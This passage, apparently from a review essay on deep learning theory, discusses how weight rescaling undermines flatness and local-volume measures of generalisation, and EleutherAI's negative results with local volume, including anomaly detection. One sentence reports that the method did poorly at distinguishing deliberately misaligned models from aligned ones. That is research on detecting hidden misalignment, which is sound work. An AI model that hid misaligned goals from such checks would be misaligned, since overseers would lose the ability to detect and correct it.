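*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) found that geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity dropped together when transformers grokked modular arithmetic. It presents this as consistent with the network's internal representations becoming simpler, not as a proof about SGD.

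### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raises an objection to all comparisons of volume. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network alters most measures of flatness but not the function the network computes, so rescaling can make a network look arbitrarily sharp without affecting how well it generalises.

For two weights that affect the output only through their product, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the largest curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues point out that under some other definitions of flatness every minimum is equally flat, because the equivalent settings form a curve of infinite length.

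One reply is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does. In the example, this gives 2 for each weight at both settings. The correction works for rescaling whole layers, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling single units can still change measures of this kind.

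Star-shaped regions partly answer this objection. In the two-weight example, the star domain has the same area around every equivalent setting, but in general its volume can change. Rescaling is a linear map, so it keeps straight lines straight and maps the star domain around one network exactly onto the star domain around the other. If it multiplies n_in weights by α and divides n_out weights by α, it multiplies the volume by α^(n_in − n_out). In the example, n_in and n_out are both 1, so the area stays the same.

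In the fully connected MNIST network, each of the 256 units in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, a constant and 128 outgoing weights. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten increases the volume by 657 orders of magnitude. Doing this to all 256 units increases it by 168,000 orders of magnitude, which is more than the 129,000 between the volumes for the smallest and largest training sets.

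This is why Fan and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues before them, scaled their random directions to the size of the weights. Rescaling a whole layer then rescales the directions too, so the measured radius stays the same. Without this correction, Fan and colleagues found the same trends on MNIST but more variation between runs. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to explain their main comparisons, although the numerical values depend on the correction.

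A Gaussian prior replaces the infinite volumes with finite probabilities and gives the weights a natural scale, but local volume still depends on the anchor. In the two-weight example, suppose the region contains all settings whose product is between 0.8 and 1.2, and each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. The star domain around (1, 1) has a probability of about 2.6 per cent. The star domain around (10, 0.1) contains only points with w₁ above 3, so its probability is less than 0.14 per cent. The function has a longer description at the second anchor because that anchor is an unlikely example of it under the prior.

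Rescaling the weights is a problem for the local estimate but not for the definition of complexity as −log P, because P, the total probability of the behaviour, includes all equivalent weight settings and does not depend on an anchor. The problem matters less when comparing networks with the same architecture and training method than when comparing networks whose weights may differ greatly in size.

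Dinh and colleagues say they could not construct the same counterexample for a measure of sharpness restricted to a random subspace, a limitation that the seminar slides *sharp minima generalize well* quote. Volume estimates also use random directions, but the factor α^(n_in − n_out) shows that this alone does not exempt them from the argument.

### EleutherAI's negative results

After introducing the KL-based estimator, EleutherAI tested whether local volume can reveal an architecture's preference for simple functions. The team measured untrained networks with one to five additional layers, five activation functions and a tenfold range of weight sizes, using 100 random seeds per setting. *Neural Redshift* had led them to expect smaller volumes for deeper networks and larger weights, but they found no such pattern.

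This is more a failure to extend the earlier findings to a new measure than a contradiction of them, because *Neural Redshift* measured the functions' complexity with Lempel-Ziv complexity and spectral analysis. Local volume around an untrained network mostly measures how precisely one must set the weights to reproduce that network. A random network can compute a simple function and still be sensitive to small changes in its weights.

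EleutherAI also trained networks on modular addition. Volumes generally fell during training, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but they did not predict which networks would learn to generalise. Networks with ReLU units had similar volumes to networks with GELU units, a smoother alternative, but more of the GELU networks grokked. The team concluded that a single number is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias, meaning its preference for some solutions over others.

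EleutherAI also tried using local volume to detect anomalous inputs. It expected unusual behaviour to break down more quickly when the weights are disturbed, so it calculated a separate local volume for each input and flagged those with small volumes. The team scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

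The small-volume rule averaged 0.380 over eight datasets, so anomalous inputs tended to have larger volumes than normal ones. Reversing the rule would give 0.620. A second method measured how far the weights had to move in each of a fixed set of random directions before the output changed by a set amount. It flagged inputs whose distances differed from those of trusted inputs, and scored 0.572 over ten datasets. The best method based on activations, the values that the network's units produce, scored 0.762. Local volume also did poorly at telling deliberately misaligned models from aligned ones.

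These tests are weak evidence about whether −log P is a valid description length, because they measure how sensitive one output is to changes in the weights, which is a different quantity from the complexity of the whole network. They are, however, evidence against local volume as a practical tool. Together with the earlier results on architectures, they led EleutherAI to stop this line of work. The team argued that training examples have a clear meaning and individual weights do not, and turned to data attribution, which studies how a model's behaviour depends on its training examples.
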